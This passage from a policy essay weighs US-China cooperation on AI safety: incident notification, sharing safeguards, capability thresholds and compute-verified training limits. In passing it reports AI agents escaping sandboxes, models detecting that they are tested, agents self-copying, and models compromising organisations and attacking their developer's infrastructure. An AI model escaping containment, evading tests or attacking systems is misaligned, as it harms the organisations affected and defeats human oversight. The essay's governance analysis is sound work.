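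Compliance would also be hard to judge when models can detect that they are being tested. New tests would help, and so would comparing test results with incidents after release.

#### Safety techniques

Rivals have sometimes helped each other with safety. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studied American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety and security technology with other nuclear powers. His main example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

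The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, and an American official described the idea in public in 1962. Soviet engineers could then design their own. In the 1990s China asked for help with more advanced locks, but Washington refused because it feared revealing too much about the design of American weapons.

Ding argues that how easily governments can share a safeguard depends on its complexity. A government can share a simple safeguard by explaining the general idea, which gives away few secrets, but a complex one depends on practical knowledge that scientists have to pass on by working together. That takes trust, which they may need years to build.

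Many AI safeguards look easy to share. A company can explain how its agent got out of a sandbox, or recommend keeping the monitoring software on a machine the agent can't reach, without revealing how it trained the model. Techniques that change how a model is trained are harder to share. For example, safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which also made chatbots far more useful and profitable. A company might reasonably refuse to give a rival its next method of that kind.

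States can exchange simple safety techniques with almost no verification, because both countries are safer if Chinese engineers use an American safeguard and the Americans lose little if they don't. The main risk is that a published description of a safeguard helps people get around it.

#### Common thresholds

States could agree on a common threshold for dangerous abilities and on what a developer must do when a model reaches it. For instance, if an agent could copy itself to outside machines without help, its developer would have to keep the weights private and report the ability to its government.

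China and the United States could apply such a rule through procedures they already have. China registers public chatbots, and the United States has introduced a nominally voluntary review of models before release, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). The review gives American officials a chance to see results that a company hasn't published.

The threshold would have to be absolute. If two governments adopted relative tiers like DeepSeek's, each would be promising only to be no more dangerous than the other, so the risk from both could rise without either breaking the agreement.

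#### Verified limits

The most ambitious agreement would limit how powerful a model anyone could train. Inspectors can't see a model's abilities from outside a building, but training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, and large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, which inspectors could compare with snapshots from a sample of chips to estimate whether any had been used for a larger run than the developer declared. The method depends on knowing who owns the chips, and nobody has yet used it to enforce an agreement between rival states.

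Such checks could be useful even if they were imperfect. Suppose the limit is the amount of computing that 100,000 chips do in a month. A hidden site with 5,000 of the same chips would need 20 months to reach it, and inspectors or a whistleblower might find the site in that time. But better algorithms would let a cheating state build equally capable AI with less computing, so the limit would have to fall over the years.

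Inspections could also reveal commercial and military secrets. Companies worry that their models' weights will be stolen, and intelligence agencies run secret programs in some data centres. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience in July that dialogue helps Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials who read that will be reluctant to let American inspectors into their laboratories.

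### Wider agreements and informal talks

The September channel includes only two countries, although an escaped agent could do harm anywhere. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund lists incidents in 2026 in which American and Chinese models went beyond their tests. Anthropic's models compromised three organisations in July alone. Other governments need such warnings too, particularly those whose companies run Chinese or American models.

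China favours a broader approach, at least officially. On 28 September, a reporter suggested that the new bilateral dialogue looked more like Washington's narrow approach than the wider one behind China's new world AI organisation, and asked whether it was enough (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), and didn't say that China had changed its position.

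The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could spread basic safety methods to countries that use Chinese models. It is poorly suited to inspecting American companies, because Washington is unlikely to accept an inspector from a body that Beijing founded. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

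In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, despite American opposition. The panel reviews evidence but can't inspect companies or give them orders, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its reports could still help governments agree on which AI abilities count as dangerous.

Scientists have gone further than governments in private meetings. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed red lines, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they asked governments to cooperate on registering models, reporting incidents and planning for emergencies. Scientists can discuss technical details that would embarrass an official, but they can't bind their governments or the companies.

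Cooperation could also go through California. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might move slowly and that the state could start building trust and institutions first. California already collects safety reports from the leading American companies, so it has something to offer. But the US Constitution doesn't let a state make a binding agreement with a foreign country without Congress's consent, so cooperation through California would probably take the form of exchanges between experts.

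### The case against an agreement

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspections, so other countries could not catch the cheating or learn from the accident.

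Beijing has also cut off talks over unrelated disputes. In August 2022 it cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It might likewise close a channel for talks about AI, just when tension made a misunderstanding more likely.

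American commitment is doubtful too. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and in November Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, so it is very difficult for them "to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could easily set up a channel, but that it was unclear whether they would use it effectively. He expects a channel to do little to reduce competition.

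These are good reasons not to slow down or give up an important advantage in return for an unverified promise. They are much weaker reasons to reject measures that do little harm if the other side cheats. An unused alert channel wastes a few salaries, and a safeguard that Chinese engineers ignore leaves the Americans no worse off. But leaders might present a channel as proof that they have dealt with the problem and then put off the harder measures.

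### Which measures depend on who is right

How useful each measure would be depends partly on whether the alarm about China is right.

| Measure | If the alarm about China is right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Useful, but outsiders must be able to raise the alarm because officials may hide accidents | Useful, especially for American warnings to China |
| Exchange of simple safety techniques | Useful, because it reaches less careful developers directly | Useful, because each country can learn from the other's accidents |
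| Shared tests | Useful if outsiders can repeat them | Useful, but must include the leading American models |
| Thresholds without outside checks | Of little use, since careless companies may ignore them | More useful, though American companies need checking too |
| Verified limits | The most protection, if inspectors can overcome secrecy | Worth the cost only if the danger from frontier AI is high in both countries |
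| Monitoring of Chinese laboratories alone | Useful | Misses much of the danger |

Notification, simple safety techniques and repeatable tests make sense whether or not the risk from China is overstated, but the dispute matters more for the details of an agreement. If Chinese officials are likely to hide accidents, the agreement needs a way for outsiders to raise the alarm and protection for whistleblowers. If American companies are the greater danger, China will want to hear about failures inside American laboratories as well as those whose effects have already crossed a border.

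The case for verified limits also depends on how dangerous one expects frontier models to become. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years should accept intrusive inspections even if the two countries are equally careless, while someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may not want them even if Chinese laboratories are more careless. Wanting the United States to outpace China also affects this choice, since a limit that binds both countries could freeze the American lead or let China close it.

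The two governments could begin with incidents that are already public. OpenAI's engineers could explain to Chinese counterparts how the agents got out and reached Hugging Face, and MiniMax's engineers could explain how M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure. Each side would learn what the other considers worth reporting before either has to send an urgent warning.
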